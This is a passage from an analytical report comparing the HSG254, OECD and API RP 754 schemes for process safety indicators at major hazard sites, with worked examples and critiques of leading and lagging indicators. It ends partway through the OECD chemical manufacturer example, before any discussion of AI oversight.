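# Three schemes for process safety indicators compared: HSG254, the OECD guidance and API RP 754, and what AI oversight can take from them

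## What process safety indicators measure and how three guides came to be written

Process safety is the prevention and control of releases of hazardous material or energy, such as a tank overflow that catches fire, a vapour cloud that explodes or a toxic gas that drifts into a town. It is distinct from personal safety, which deals with slips, falls, cuts and other injuries to individual workers. A process safety indicator is a figure that managers collect regularly to learn whether their protections against hazardous releases still work. A refinery might count its leaks each quarter or calculate the share of its pressure relief valves tested on time.

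Three bodies have written guides to choosing these figures. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, published HSG254. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly industrialised countries, published guidance for companies and a companion volume for public authorities and communities. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, issues a standard, Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). The guides differ on what to count, who sets the definitions and who sees the results.

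All three guides are for major hazard sites, which hold enough flammable, explosive or toxic material for a single accident to kill many people, possibly including people off site. Refineries and chemical works are familiar examples. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry* (2008) lists paper mills, ports, food refrigeration plants and firework stores among the businesses that have had significant chemical accidents. In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations govern such sites. HSE's *Understanding COMAH* (2022) explains that operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the consequences for people and the environment.

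A company meets a duty of that kind through its safety management system, meaning the policies, procedures, roles and records it uses to control its hazards. The system sets out who may alter a pipe and with whose approval, what permit a welder needs to work near a tank, and how often someone measures the thickness of a vessel wall. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), or HSG254, calls each part that deals with one risk or activity a "risk control system", or control for short. Both HSE and the OECD wrote for companies that already have a safety management system, and the indicators are meant to check whether it works.

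### Why injury rates say little about explosions

The safety figure most familiar to company boards is the injury rate, for instance the number of injuries that keep a worker off the job divided by total hours worked. According to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), BP and the wider refining and chemical industries typically relied on trends in workplace accidents of this sort before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery.

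The two kinds of harm have different causes. A worker may slip because a stair is wet and she is in a hurry, while a vessel may burst because corrosion has thinned its wall or a relief valve has stuck. If a company runs an excellent campaign about stairs and handrails but neglects to test its valves, its injury rate can fall while the danger of an explosion grows. *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), from the IChemE Safety Centre, an industry-funded group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, states that nobody can infer from the lost-time injury rate whether a process safety problem is developing.

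Counting explosions instead hardly helps. The OECD (2003), in the interim version of its guidance, pointed out that significant accidents are relatively rare, vary widely in their effects and arise from complex combinations of technical, organisational and human failings. Suppose that one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. Over ten years, the first has about a 99 per cent chance of no explosion and the second about a 90 per cent chance. A director whose plant has gone ten years without an explosion has therefore learned almost nothing about which of the two she runs. The OECD added that nobody can count the accidents that safety work prevented.

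HSE observes that chance alone often decides whether a system failure ends in a minor mishap or a catastrophe. A count of disasters therefore reflects both the state of the plant and chance, with no way to separate the two. Managers can, however, observe the condition of the plant's protections every month.

### Layers with holes

HSE took its account of how protections fail from the psychologist James Reason, and HSG254 reproduces a diagram from his *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason drew a site's defences as slices set one behind another, with holes representing the weaknesses in each. A hazard that gets through a hole in one slice usually meets solid material in the next. A major accident happens when holes in several slices line up and leave a clear path, which Reason labelled the accident trajectory. Engineers often call the diagram the Swiss cheese model.

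Several safeguards can prevent or contain a spill when a petrol tank is being filled. An operator watches a gauge that shows the level, an alarm sounds if the level rises too far, an automatic valve then cuts the flow, and a wall around the tank catches what spills. If the gauge sticks, the alarm still sounds, and if the alarm has failed too, the valve still closes. A broken alarm can therefore go unnoticed for months. According to HSE, the main reason to measure process safety is to provide ongoing assurance that risks are under adequate control. Managers cannot assume this, because most systems deteriorate over time, and the failures found after a disaster often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed that their controls worked.

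Holes can also open without anyone making a decision. The causes the OECD gives include complacency, poor training, staff changes and the loss of institutional memory. Its 2008 guidance describes a plant that installs several alarm systems at different times and makes one operator responsible for all of them. Each alarm may work perfectly, but the operator can no longer tell which to heed and may fail to react to the critical one.

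HSE acknowledges one limit of the diagram, which is that a significant failing in a single critical barrier may be enough to cause a major accident. The IChemE Safety Centre prefers the image of a chain, because several failures within one area, such as engineering or staff competence, can produce an incident while the other areas are sound. The diagram may also lead readers to multiply the failure rates of the defences, which is valid only if they fail independently. Three independent defences that each fail one time in ten should let through only one hazard in a thousand, but a cut in the maintenance budget can weaken all three at once. Managers would therefore be wrong to conclude from the diagram that one bad reading does not matter.

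Companies already had two ways of looking for weaknesses in their safety systems: audits and workplace inspections. Audits are formal, infrequent examinations of the management system. HSE warns that they can be too infrequent to catch rapid change, and that auditors may confirm that the right system exists without asking whether it delivers safety. Workplace inspections are much more frequent, but the OECD notes that they tend to cover aspects of worker safety rather than the systems critical to preventing chemical accidents.

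Indicators fill the gap between audits and routine inspections. For example, an auditor might visit a site every two years and confirm that it has a written schedule for testing relief valves, while a supervisor walks round every day looking for blocked exits and missing guardrails. If technicians start to fall behind with the tests in March, a year before the next audit, the supervisor has no reason to ask about them. A monthly figure for tests completed on time would show the delay in April. HSE does not offer indicators as a substitute for audits. An audit finding may suggest a new indicator, and an unusual reading may suggest something for auditors to investigate.

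### Leading and lagging

In HSE's usage, a leading indicator is a routine check, such as a monthly figure for valve tests, that the actions a control depends on are being done as intended. For the control "inspection and maintenance", HSE's example is the percentage of safety-critical plant inspected on schedule. A lagging indicator shows that a control has failed to deliver its intended result. For the same control, that would be the number of times safety-critical equipment broke down because a component wore out. The breakdown need not hurt anyone or cause a leak, because HSE also counts near misses that reveal the failure of an important control. HSG254 requires one indicator of each kind for every critical control, which HSE calls dual assurance.

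The OECD calls roughly the same pair "activities indicators" (leading) and "outcome indicators" (lagging). It says a company needs both because an outcome indicator shows whether the company got the result it wanted, but not why, and an activities indicator can help explain the reason.

Experts disagree about where to draw the line between leading and lagging indicators. The IChemE Safety Centre records two competing meanings of "leading". One covers measures of whether people are doing the right things, and the other covers counts of the first holes in a barrier, which the Centre regards as lagging indicators of that barrier. It also cautions that neither kind predicts the future, despite the word "leading". A good figure for valve tests means that one known protection is in order, but it doesn't reveal what the company has forgotten to measure.

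### How the guides came to be written

The OECD started first, in 1998, when Marcel Chapron, the French delegate to its Working Group on Chemical Accidents, suggested that the group develop indicators to go with its *Guiding Principles*, a general manual on preventing and responding to chemical accidents. An expert group under Kim Jennings of the US Environmental Protection Agency met six times between 1999 and 2002, with members from governments, industry, trade unions and environmental organisations. The resulting 2003 guidance addressed companies, public authorities and the communities that live near hazardous sites. One argument for including communities was that two decades of regulations and voluntary programmes for industry and government had brought no observable fall in major accidents, at least in the Canadian chemical industry. The OECD labelled the document interim and asked for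 volunteers to try it out.

During that trial, HSE and the Chemical Industries Association, the British industry's trade body, were working with companies on their own method. HSE traces this work to the investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. HSG254, published in 2006, sets out a six-step procedure.

The two guides drew on each other. The OECD states that HSE took the OECD's 2003 guidance into account, and that the OECD's 2008 revision based its step-by-step procedure on HSE's. The OECD's version has seven steps, largely because it makes acting on the results a separate step, while HSE covers this within its third and fourth steps. The OECD also reprinted, with credit, HSE's list of the benefits that companies had reported. From its own 2003 guidance, the OECD kept the long list of safety topics with suggested indicators for each. Agreement between HSE and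 the OECD on procedure should therefore count as one opinion rather than two.

RP 754 has a separate origin. API first published it in 2010, in response to a recommendation the CSB made after Texas City. Its definitions of events grew out of work by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry group within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* reports that members of its committee helped draft the API standard, and that CCPS then revised its guide in 2011 so that companies could classify incidents the same way with either document. API invited a broad range of participants, but the CSB regretted that regulators, community leaders and environmental groups were absent from the drafting committee. The OECD's expert group had included people from government and environmental organisations.

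| Date | Document | Who wrote it | For whom | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | OECD interim guidance | Expert group from governments, industry, unions and environmental groups | Companies, public authorities, communities | Voluntary |
| 2006 | HSG254 | HSE with the Chemical Industries Association | Senior managers and safety professionals at major hazard sites | Not compulsory, but normally enough to comply with the law |
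| 2008 | OECD revised guidance | Smaller expert group, after a trial by volunteers | Companies; a separate volume for authorities and communities | Voluntary |
| 2010; later editions 2016, 2021, 2026 | RP 754 | API committee under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) | Refineries and petrochemical plants; others may adopt it | Voluntary industry standard |

### What the law makes of them

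Of the three, HSG254 has the closest tie to the law. HSE tells companies that they need not follow it, that they will normally be doing enough to comply with the law if they do, and that inspectors may cite it as an example of good practice. The legal duties come from the COMAH Regulations and other health and safety law. A company that uses another method would be wise to have an explanation ready, because a second *Understanding COMAH* booklet, separate from the one on operators' duties, lists key performance measures among the topics that inspectors examine.

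The OECD's guidance is voluntary. The OECD Council's *Recommendation concerning Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2004) gave it some official weight by recommending that governments take the indicator guidance into account in their national programmes. Unlike Council Decisions, Recommendations do not bind member countries, and this one put no duty on companies.

RP 754 is a voluntary consensus standard approved by ANSI. The front matter of the first edition, API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), advises users to review local, state and federal laws for their own circumstances. HSE offers more, assuring companies that if they follow its guidance they will normally be doing enough. API did not limit the standard to plants covered by the US government's process safety rules. API's *Recommended Practice 754*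 page says the third edition can be used in any industry where a loss of containment could cause harm, and lists annexes for pipelines, service stations and drilling.

As of October 2026, RP 754 is the only one of the three guides with a new edition. HSE updated its HSG254 page in August 2025 but still offers the 2006 text there. The OECD still lists its 2008 indicator guidance, which refers to the second edition of the *Guiding Principles*, the manual it accompanies. The OECD (2023) has since issued a third edition of that manual, together with a new Decision-Recommendation that consolidates its legal instruments of 1988 and 2004.

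API published the fourth edition of RP 754 on 6 August 2026, replacing the 2021 third edition. API (2026) says that the new edition adjusts cost thresholds for inflation, refines the guidance on fires, explosions and unignited releases, and clarifies definitions. The cost thresholds help decide which events count, so a fire that did just enough damage to count under the third edition may not count under the fourth. A company's total could then fall from one year to the next without any improvement in its plant.

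## HSG254: a lagging and a leading indicator for each control

A company that follows HSG254 starts from the accidents its site could have and works back to the routine checks that should prevent them. HSE divides this into six steps, in which the company (1) puts people in charge, (2) decides what could go wrong and where, (3) lists its controls and sets a lagging indicator for each, (4) picks out the parts of each control that matter most and sets leading indicators for them, (5) collects and reports the figures, and (6) reviews them. HSE doesn't prescribe standard indicators, so two companies with similar tanks may choose different ones and be unable to compare results.

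HSG254 gives most of its reasoning in Steps 2 to 4, using the example of a company that stores liquid chemicals for other firms. The company has two tank farms of 80 tanks each, which were once separate businesses. Ships unload at a jetty through flexible hoses, pipelines carry the liquid across a field and a small public road to the tanks, and road tankers take it away. The customers' contract drivers fill their own vehicles. The chemicals stored include petrol, hexane, styrene and concentrated sulphuric acid.

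### Steps 1 and 2: the people and the scenarios

In Step 1 the company appoints a champion, usually a safety professional, who makes the business case for the indicators and gets them into use. A large company will probably need a team as well, and HSE wants employees on it because they know at first hand how systems deteriorate. Senior managers also have to take part, as they will be the main readers of the figures. HSE expects them to agree that the chosen indicators give them enough information to be satisfied that the risks are under control.

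Step 2 begins with choosing which level of the organisation the indicators are for. An indicator for one plant can be very specific, such as the condition of the hoses at one jetty, while the directors of a company with many sites need a short summary. One of the two ways HSE offers to build that summary is a traffic-light scheme, in which a site's light for a control turns red if any plant on the site is red, and the company's light turns red if any site is red. Any red light at a plant therefore shows at the top, but in a large company the top light would seldom be green. If 20 plants each have a bad month one time in twenty, independently of each other, at least one will be red in about 64 per cent of months.

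The alternative is to give more weight to the controls that matter most at each plant. In HSE's diagram, staff competence counts three times at one plant and permits to work count twice, while the other four controls count once each. Directors would then see a red rating less often, but they might never learn of trouble in a lightly weighted control.

HSE also wants the number of indicators kept small. Busy managers lose interest in a long list, and even the largest organisations need only a few indicators, covering their main risks. An organisation that finds a problem in one control should then check the others.

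The company next writes down its hazard scenarios, the ways a major accident could begin. One scenario at the storage site is a loss of liquid from the pipelines at the dock. For each scenario the company identifies the immediate cause, which HSE defines as the final failure mechanism that leads to a loss of containment. A hose may have worn through or corroded, a vehicle may have hit it, or the pressure inside it may have risen too high. An operator may have overfilled a tank or left a valve open. Each immediate cause has underlying causes that HSE calls primary causes, which for wear include abrasion and vibration. Companies should also look at past incidents, near misses and audit findings, and should involve workforce representatives so that the indicators address the concerns of the people who run the plant.

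### Step 3: the desired safety outcome and the lagging indicator

Step 3 connects causes to controls. The storage company draws up a matrix with its ten controls down the side and seven challenges to the plant along the top: wear, corrosion, damage, over- or under-pressure, fire and explosion, overfilling, and other accidental releases. Its controls for wear are inspection and maintenance, staff competence, plant design and the control of plant changes. Its controls for overfilling are staff competence, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms.

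For each control, the company writes a desired safety outcome, a statement of what the control achieves when it succeeds. All the later steps depend on this statement, because people can't measure success until they agree what it is. HSE admits that the outcome is often hard to describe for a control that has existed for years. It suggests asking why the company has the control, what it delivers for safety and what would happen without it. For inspection and maintenance, one answer is that worn components never cause safety-critical equipment to break down. "All inspections completed on time" would be a poor answer because it describes the work rather than the result, so a lagging indicator based on it would merely repeat the leading one.

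The lagging indicator for this control is the number of breakdowns from wear. HSE advises companies to state the outcome positively but count the failures, because success should be the normal result and counting successes would produce too much data. A site that makes thousands of transfers a year would then record only the few that went wrong.

Each time a lagging indicator shows that a control has failed, the company should investigate why and apply the lessons across the whole organisation. HSE describes tolerances only for leading indicators.

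### Step 4: leading indicators and tolerances

A control such as inspection and maintenance involves too many tasks to measure them all. In Step 4 the company therefore identifies the control's critical elements, the actions that must work for the control to deliver its outcome. HSE suggests asking which activities staff must get right every time, which parts of the control tend to deteriorate, and which activities staff carry out most often. For the storage site's hoses, the critical elements include inspecting them and repairing faults within set times. The company then sets a leading indicator for each element it decides to monitor.

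Every leading indicator needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers hear of a departure from expected performance. HSE's example is the percentage of safety-critical maintenance that is overdue. With a tolerance of zero, managers hear about even one late job. If the tolerance is 5 per cent and 200 jobs fall due in a quarter, they hear only when more than ten are late.

HSE says that the management team should set this tolerance, not the person responsible for the activity, because it determines when managers step in. A further reason, which HSE does not give, is that a maintenance supervisor who set his own tolerance would be deciding when his superiors learn that he has fallen behind. He might choose 20 per cent because his backlog has never been worse than that, and managers would then hear nothing while it grew from 5 per cent to 19. He could do this without being dishonest,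 since people who live with a backlog come to regard it as normal.

Managers can also get the figure wrong. They know less than the supervisor about which jobs can wait, and a percentage counts a late test on a tank's only overfill alarm the same as a late test on a gauge with two backups. HSE accepts that a company may at first set a tolerance too leniently or too strictly, and includes tolerances in the Step 6 review.

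Someone must also follow up every departure from a tolerance, because otherwise, as HSE puts it, "there is little point in collecting the information". If a chart shows that a tenth of the hoses have missed their inspection, those hoses remain uninspected until someone sends a technician, and staff who see managers ignore the chart for six months will stop taking it seriously. A tolerance only determines when senior managers get involved, so the supervisor still has to deal with a single late inspection that falls within it.

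### The storage site's inspection and maintenance indicators

The company in HSE's example first generates more candidate indicators than it needs, including nine for inspection and maintenance, and then cuts them to one lagging and at most two leading indicators per control. To choose, it considers whether anyone would notice the event, how often staff could measure it, and whether someone already records the data. It also considers whether the indicator would reveal abnormal conditions before a serious event, and whether each leading indicator links to the lagging one.

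| Candidate | Kind | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected leaks because a hose, coupling, pump, valve, flange, pipe, tank or instrument failed | Lagging | Keep | Covers the widest range of equipment, where most problems are likely |
| Leaks because of blocked tank vents | Lagging | Drop | The count of tank failures can capture them |
| Fires or explosions from static electricity | Lagging | Drop | Rare, and hard to attribute with certainty; incident investigations can pick them up |
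| Fires or explosions from faulty electrical equipment | Lagging | Drop | Too rare to be of much use |
| Fires or explosions in which detection or fire-fighting equipment failed | Lagging | Drop | Rare, and better placed under emergency arrangements |
| Share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested | Leading | Keep | Shows how reliable the equipment is and prompts the company to ask why items failed |
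| Share of identified maintenance actions completed on time | Leading | Keep | Shows any backlog of faults on safety-critical equipment |
| Share of inspections completed on schedule | Leading | Drop | Widely used, but equipment performance is much closer to the desired outcome |
| Share of fault-trend analyses completed on schedule | Leading | Drop | May not show that anyone is fixing the reliability problems |

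The company drops four candidate lagging indicators, and rarity is a reason against three of them. A count that stays at zero for years gives managers nothing to act on, whereas leaks from worn hoses and couplings may happen often enough to show a trend. The drawback is that this control has no separate routine figure for fires and explosions, the events the company fears most.

The choice of leading indicators is odder. The company chooses not to track the share of safety-critical plant inspected on schedule, which is the example HSE uses in Step 4 to explain what a leading indicator is. HSE argues that the company can only know how its equipment performs if the scheduled inspections have taken place, so the performance figure already covers them.

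That holds only if the company divides by all the equipment due for inspection. Suppose 200 hoses are due, technicians inspect 120, and 114 of those are in order. The result is 95 per cent of the hoses inspected but only 57 per cent of the hoses due. The words "when inspected or tested" suggest the first calculation, which would hide the 80 missed inspections. The maintenance indicator would not reveal them either, because technicians who inspect fewer hoses find fewer faults to repair. A company that copied the example would do well to report the number of missed inspections too.

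### The storage site's instrument and alarm indicators

For instruments and alarms, the desired safety outcome is that they correctly indicate when process conditions exceed safe operating limits. The eight candidate indicators and HSE's reasons follow.

| Candidate | Kind | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical instruments or alarms that fail to operate as designed, in use or during testing | Lagging | Keep | Detects every failure, whether or not a leak follows |
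| Overfilling of a tank or road tanker because a level indicator or alarm failed | Lagging | Drop | A subset of the indicator kept |
| Over- or under-pressure in a tank or road tanker because a level indicator or alarm failed | Lagging | Drop | A subset of the indicator kept |
| Transfers at the wrong flow rate or pressure because a meter, gauge or alarm failed | Lagging | Drop | A subset of the indicator kept |
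| Share of functional tests completed on schedule | Leading | Keep | A main input to keeping instruments and alarms working |
| Share of repairs to faulty instruments and alarms completed on schedule | Leading | Keep | A main input to keeping instruments and alarms working |
| Share of instruments and alarms that correctly indicate process conditions | Leading | Drop | The testing and maintenance system will cover it |
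| Share of instruments and alarms that activate at the desired set point | Leading | Drop | The testing and maintenance system will cover it |

For alarms, the company uses the test schedule as a leading indicator and the test results as a lagging one, whereas for hoses it kept the results of inspections and tests as a leading indicator and dropped the schedule.

### A failed test can be leading or lagging

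The reversal arises because HSE defines the terms in two ways. Under the first definition, any failure to achieve the desired safety outcome is lagging. Under the second, an indicator is leading if it records weaknesses found during routine checks, and lagging if it records weaknesses revealed after an incident or adverse event.

The two definitions agree for hoses but conflict for alarms. The desired outcome for hoses is that none leaks. A worn hose found during an inspection is a leading result under both definitions, because the technician found the weakness before the outcome failed and did so in a routine check. The desired outcome for alarms is that they work. If an alarm stays silent during a test, the failure is lagging under one definition, because the company has not achieved the outcome. It is leading under the other, because the technician found it in a routine check, without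 any incident. HSE classes the failure as lagging and does not mention the conflict.

One failed test could even count under two controls. The outcome for inspection and maintenance requires that instruments, among other equipment, not fail. A high-level alarm that fails its test could therefore lower a leading indicator under that control and raise the lagging indicator under instruments and alarms. HSE notes that a company could include the alarm indicators in its wider inspection scheme, and it would then have to decide where to count a failed test.

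It makes practical sense to count test failures as a lagging indicator. An overfill alarm has nothing to respond to on most days, so without tests a fault might go unnoticed until a tank overflows. Tests reveal faults safely, and they produce enough failures to show a trend.

The drawback is that the number of failures found depends on the number of tests. Suppose a site has 100 alarms and four of them have failed without anyone noticing. If technicians test all 100, the leading indicator is 100 per cent and the lagging indicator is four. If they test only 50, the leading indicator falls to 50 per cent and the lagging indicator falls, on average, to two. The lagging figure has improved only because the company tested fewer alarms, and on average two failed alarms are still in service. Dividing the failures by the number of tests removes this distortion, since the average is then 4 per cent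 in both cases. A company could also report failures in use separately from failures in tests, because an alarm that stays silent while a tank is overfilling is much more serious than one that fails a test.

### Steps 5 and 6: reading the two figures together

Step 5 sets up the reporting. HSE has found that companies usually already collect the necessary data for quality control or business efficiency. It recommends that one person gather the figures, compile the report and raise the alarm when a figure passes its tolerance. The report should fit on a single sheet and show each lagging indicator beside the leading indicators for the same control. At the storage site, the company does not treat earth bonding as a separate control because inspection and maintenance covers it. That leaves nine controls, for which the final table lists nine lagging and 15 leading indicators. This is a fairly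 large number, given that HSE expects managers to tire of long lists.

In Step 6, senior managers routinely review performance against each risk. Every few years they also review the whole set of indicators, because a new process, changes to the plant or the loss of experienced staff may have changed the main risks.

Step 6 also explains what it means when the two kinds of indicator disagree. If a group of leading indicators is poor but the lagging indicator is satisfactory, HSE says the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control measure that matters. HSE calls this "measuring in the wrong place". Its example is a company that tracks how many people have completed induction training, when the safety of a process depends on their competence in one particular task. If the leading indicators are on target and closely linked to the control but the lagging indicator is poor,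 the control itself is probably ineffective, and the company is "doing the wrong thing".

HSE's explanations are reasonable first guesses, but each pattern has other causes.

When leading figures are poor but lagging figures are good, it may only be that too little time has passed. A hose that misses an inspection in March may not wear through until the following year. Chance also matters when failures are few. Suppose that well-inspected hoses leak on average once every two years and neglected ones once a year. The chance of a quarter without a leak is about 88 per cent with good inspection and 78 per cent with neglect, so a leak-free quarter is only weak evidence of good inspection. A manager who followed the rule after such a quarter might conclude that the company was measuring in the wrong place, and drop the one indicator that had shown the neglect.

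Unreported failures produce the same pattern. In *Safety Performance Indicators in the Explosives Sector*, Sugden, Healey and colleagues (2009) point out that lagging indicators are only as good as people's use of the reporting system and the quality of the investigations. If investigators miss an incident's deeper causes, the indicators will probably show human error as the main cause.

The storage site is exposed to this problem because seven of its nine lagging indicators count only events with a particular cause, such as unclear procedures or a deficient plant change. If a coupling leaks from wear but an investigator blames the operator who connected it, the leak is counted under staff competence instead of maintenance. Poor results on the leading indicators for maintenance then look irrelevant.

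The alarm example shows a third way this pattern can arise. When technicians miss half their tests, they find fewer failures, so the leading figure gets worse as the lagging one gets better. Managers who followed the rule would then turn their attention away from the tests, even though the only problem is the missed tests.

Good leading figures and poor lagging figures can also occur together by chance. A control that fails twice a year on average will fail four or more times in about one year out of seven, even if its condition doesn't change. Lagging figures will also rise if a company persuades its operators to report every near miss, even though the plant is no worse. And hoses that wore during an earlier period of neglect may burst after inspections are back on schedule.

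Sometimes the control is ineffective, as HSE suspects, but HSE's label misses the reason. A figure for tests completed on time does not show whether the technician tested the alarm properly or only signed the form. If the tests are the right ones but are done badly, the company should improve the testing before it considers replacing the control.

Before managers drop a leading indicator or redesign a control, they need to know how many failures to expect in an ordinary period, whether reporting has changed, and whether staff are carrying out as many tests as before. HSE sets no minimum number of events for these decisions and does not explain how to interpret leading and lagging figures that agree. Good figures on both are the assurance the company wants, but a site would also show them if technicians signed for tests they had skipped and operators did not report failures.

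### What happened when explosives firms tried it

HSE commissioned *Application of performance indicators in the explosives sectors*, known as RR759, partly to identify how far firms in a sample industry understood and applied dual assurance. Four explosives companies, which ran more than 20 licensed sites between them, volunteered for the pilot group. Sugden and colleagues report that the participants saw operational procedures and employee attitudes as the main areas for indicators, because both were critical to safety and could degrade unnoticed. They do not say how many firms understood dual assurance, but they describe considerable difficulties when the companies tried to apply HSG254.

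The companies generated so many possible indicators that the process became hard to manage. They struggled to find indicators that meant the same thing at different sites, to combine scores for higher levels of management, and to decide when an indicator had stopped being useful. All of them found the work time-consuming. None found a satisfactory way to measure staff competence, though they considered it an essential control. In HSE's storage example, the indicator for competence is the share of staff who have "the required level of competence", but a note leaves the company to determine what training and experience that takes.

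The companies also had difficulty setting targets and tolerances for leading indicators, because for most activities at an explosives site anything below 100 per cent is unacceptable and staff usually correct any shortfall very quickly. Managers learn little from a monthly figure that is nearly always 100 per cent, even if the work behind it is excellent.

The companies' indicators also had little in common. According to HSE's *Safety performance indicators in the explosives sector*, its laboratory therefore developed a worked example for the industry, on the disposal of waste explosives. Sugden and colleagues, who describe the example at an early stage, list seven lagging and 22 leading indicators. They note that there are very few lagging indicators for the number of controls, and call this a common finding. The pairing therefore fails where companies most need early warning. A scheme that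 requires a count of failures for each control works best at a site with many small, survivable failures, and an explosives site has few.

As in the storage example, the line between leading and lagging indicators was not firm. Sugden and colleagues list the share of staff who take the correct action as a lagging indicator when measured in an emergency and as a leading one when measured in an exercise. They use "outcome" for leading indicators in their abstract but for lagging ones, as the OECD does, in the body of the paper.

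## OECD guidance: outcome and activities indicators chosen from a list of safety topics

The OECD's 2008 guidance for industry supplies ready-made statements of success, whereas a company that follows HSG254 writes its own for each control. Chapter 3 of the OECD guidance covers 29 safety topics, each with a target (a short statement of the objective) and suggested outcome and activities indicators. A company picks the topics that matter most at its site and adapts the indicators or writes new ones. Chapter 2 sets out seven steps for choosing and using the indicators: form a team, identify the key issues, define outcome indicators, define activities indicators, collect and report the data, act on the findings, and review the indicators.

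The OECD tells companies to use only the parts that help them and not to treat the list as a checklist. It suggests "perhaps no more than a dozen" topics. In its most detailed example, a chemical manufacturer uses one outcome indicator and three activities indicators for a single topic. At that rate, twelve topics would need 48 figures, twice the number that HSE's storage site reports.

### The 29 topics

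| Group | Topics | One suggested outcome indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, personnel and general management | Safety policy; goals; leadership; safety management; staffing and training; internal communication; working environment; performance review | Extent to which employees pass periodic assessments of competence |
| General procedures | Hazard identification and risk assessment; documentation; procedures and work permits; management of change; contractor safety; product stewardship (the producer's care for how customers handle its products) | Number of incidents from risks that no assessment had identified |
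| Technical issues | Research and development; design; inherently safer processes (for example, those using less hazardous material); industry standards; storage; maintenance | Extent of safety devices that do not work when tested |
| External co-operation | Public authorities; the public and other stakeholders; other companies | Number of complaints from the public about safety |
| Emergency preparedness and response | On-site planning; support for off-site planning; co-operation among companies | Number of problems found when testing or using the on-site plan |
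| Accident and near-miss reporting | Reporting; investigation; follow-up | Extent to which accidents recur with the same or similar causes |

A broad list can help a company notice something it has neglected. A team that works only from accident scenarios might never ask whether neighbours trust what the company tells them, a question the OECD includes under external co-operation.

The suggested indicators vary in quality. One outcome indicator for co-operation with public authorities is a fall in the number of safety questions they ask. That might show growing confidence in the company, but it might also show that the inspectorate has lost staff. The indicators for reporting include the number of days since the last recordable incident and the rate of injuries that cause lost time. Counting the days gives employees a reason to keep quiet as the number grows, and the injury rate is a poor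 guide to the danger of an explosion. The OECD itself observes that people tend not to report events that have no consequences, and it wants companies to hear of as many near misses as possible.

The list also divides outcomes from activities differently from HSG254. For HSE's storage site, the share of alarm tests completed on schedule is a leading indicator. The OECD lists the same measure, tests carried out against tests planned, as an outcome indicator for maintenance. It also lists the backlog of safety-critical maintenance as an outcome indicator, while HSE uses a version of that measure to explain tolerances for leading indicators. The OECD's activities indicators for maintenance mostly cover whether the company has a system, such as one for testing safety devices or logging repairs.

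This fits poorly with the OECD's own definition, under which activities indicators check whether a company is carrying out its priority actions as intended. Completing tests on time is such an action. A company that takes one outcome indicator and one activities indicator from the maintenance topic could report that it has a testing system and that it completed 95 per cent of its planned tests, and still have no figure for how many devices worked. That pair would not satisfy HSE's principle of dual assurance, because neither indicator shows whether the control achieved its result.

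### Management of change in full

Management of change is the process by which a company reviews a change before making it. The OECD includes it because inadequately reviewed changes have led to accidents. Its definition of a change covers new equipment, technology and software, as well as staff cuts or increases, administrative adjustments and temporary modifications. The target is that "change is managed to ensure that it does not increase, or create, risks." The OECD suggests three outcome indicators and seven activities indicators for this topic.

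| Kind | Suggested indicator |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Extent to which changes follow the company's procedures |
| Outcome | Number of incidents that result from a failure to manage a change properly |
| Outcome | Percentage of change requests handled as emergencies, meaning that they need immediate attention for safety reasons |
| Activities | Does the company have a clear definition of a change? |
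| Activities | Do its procedures cover every stage from planning to follow-up, with approval before the next stage, risk assessment, clear responsibilities and a control form? |
| Activities | Do the procedures cover changes to the organisation and its staff as well as technical changes? |
| Activities | Do they cover temporary changes, including pilot projects, as well as permanent ones? |
| Activities | Do they provide for a risk assessment or other review, including one before start-up, by competent people independent of those proposing the change? |
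| Activities | Do clear rules require staff to update technical documents? |
| Activities | Do clear rules require the company to update instructions, and to inform and train employees, before the change takes effect? |

The percentage of emergency requests is hard to interpret without looking at the requests themselves. It may rise because the plant has developed more faults that cannot wait, or because engineers have found that calling a request an emergency gets it through faster.

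All seven activities indicators concern what the company's rules contain, so a company with good rules could answer "yes" to every question each quarter while its engineers ignored the rules. The OECD says the yes-or-no wording is not meant to dictate how a company measures the indicator, and it advises choosing measures that change when the situation changes. For example, a company could measure independent review by the share of last quarter's changes that an independent reviewer had approved before work began. If the reviewer had approved 45 out of 50, the company could look into the other five.

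### A chemical manufacturer goes through the seven steps

The OECD guidance illustrates the steps with three fictional businesses: a chemical manufacturer, a small firm that formulates specialty chemicals and a warehouse. The manufacturer has struggled to resolve several safety problems and learns about indicators at a trade association meeting.

In Step 1, the manufacturer forms a team of the plant manager and the health and safety officer and gives it a budget and a deadline. It tells employees about the plan through its Safety Committee and invites their questions. The step can be much simpler in a small business such as the warehouse, where the owner asks the day-shift manager to help him.

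Step 2 is to decide what most needs watching. The OECD warns that many companies ask what they can measure instead of what they should, so it leaves the question of how to measure for later steps. One method it offers is to trace how each major hazard could lead to an accident, identify the barriers along each path and monitor at least one of them. HSE sets a higher minimum, a pair of indicators for every critical control.

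The manufacturer starts instead from its incident reports. Several incidents followed recent changes to equipment, processes or staff, so it chooses management of change as one of its topics. The team then adds three members: the co-ordinator of the change process, an engineer who has requested and reviewed changes, and a shift manager who has carried them out.

In Step 3, the team asks "what would success look like?" and agrees that changes should not raise the risk of an accident. This leads the team to the OECD's target for management of change and to the number of incidents caused by badly managed changes. The shift manager points out that incidents usually rise with the number of changes, so the team decides to measure incidents per change.

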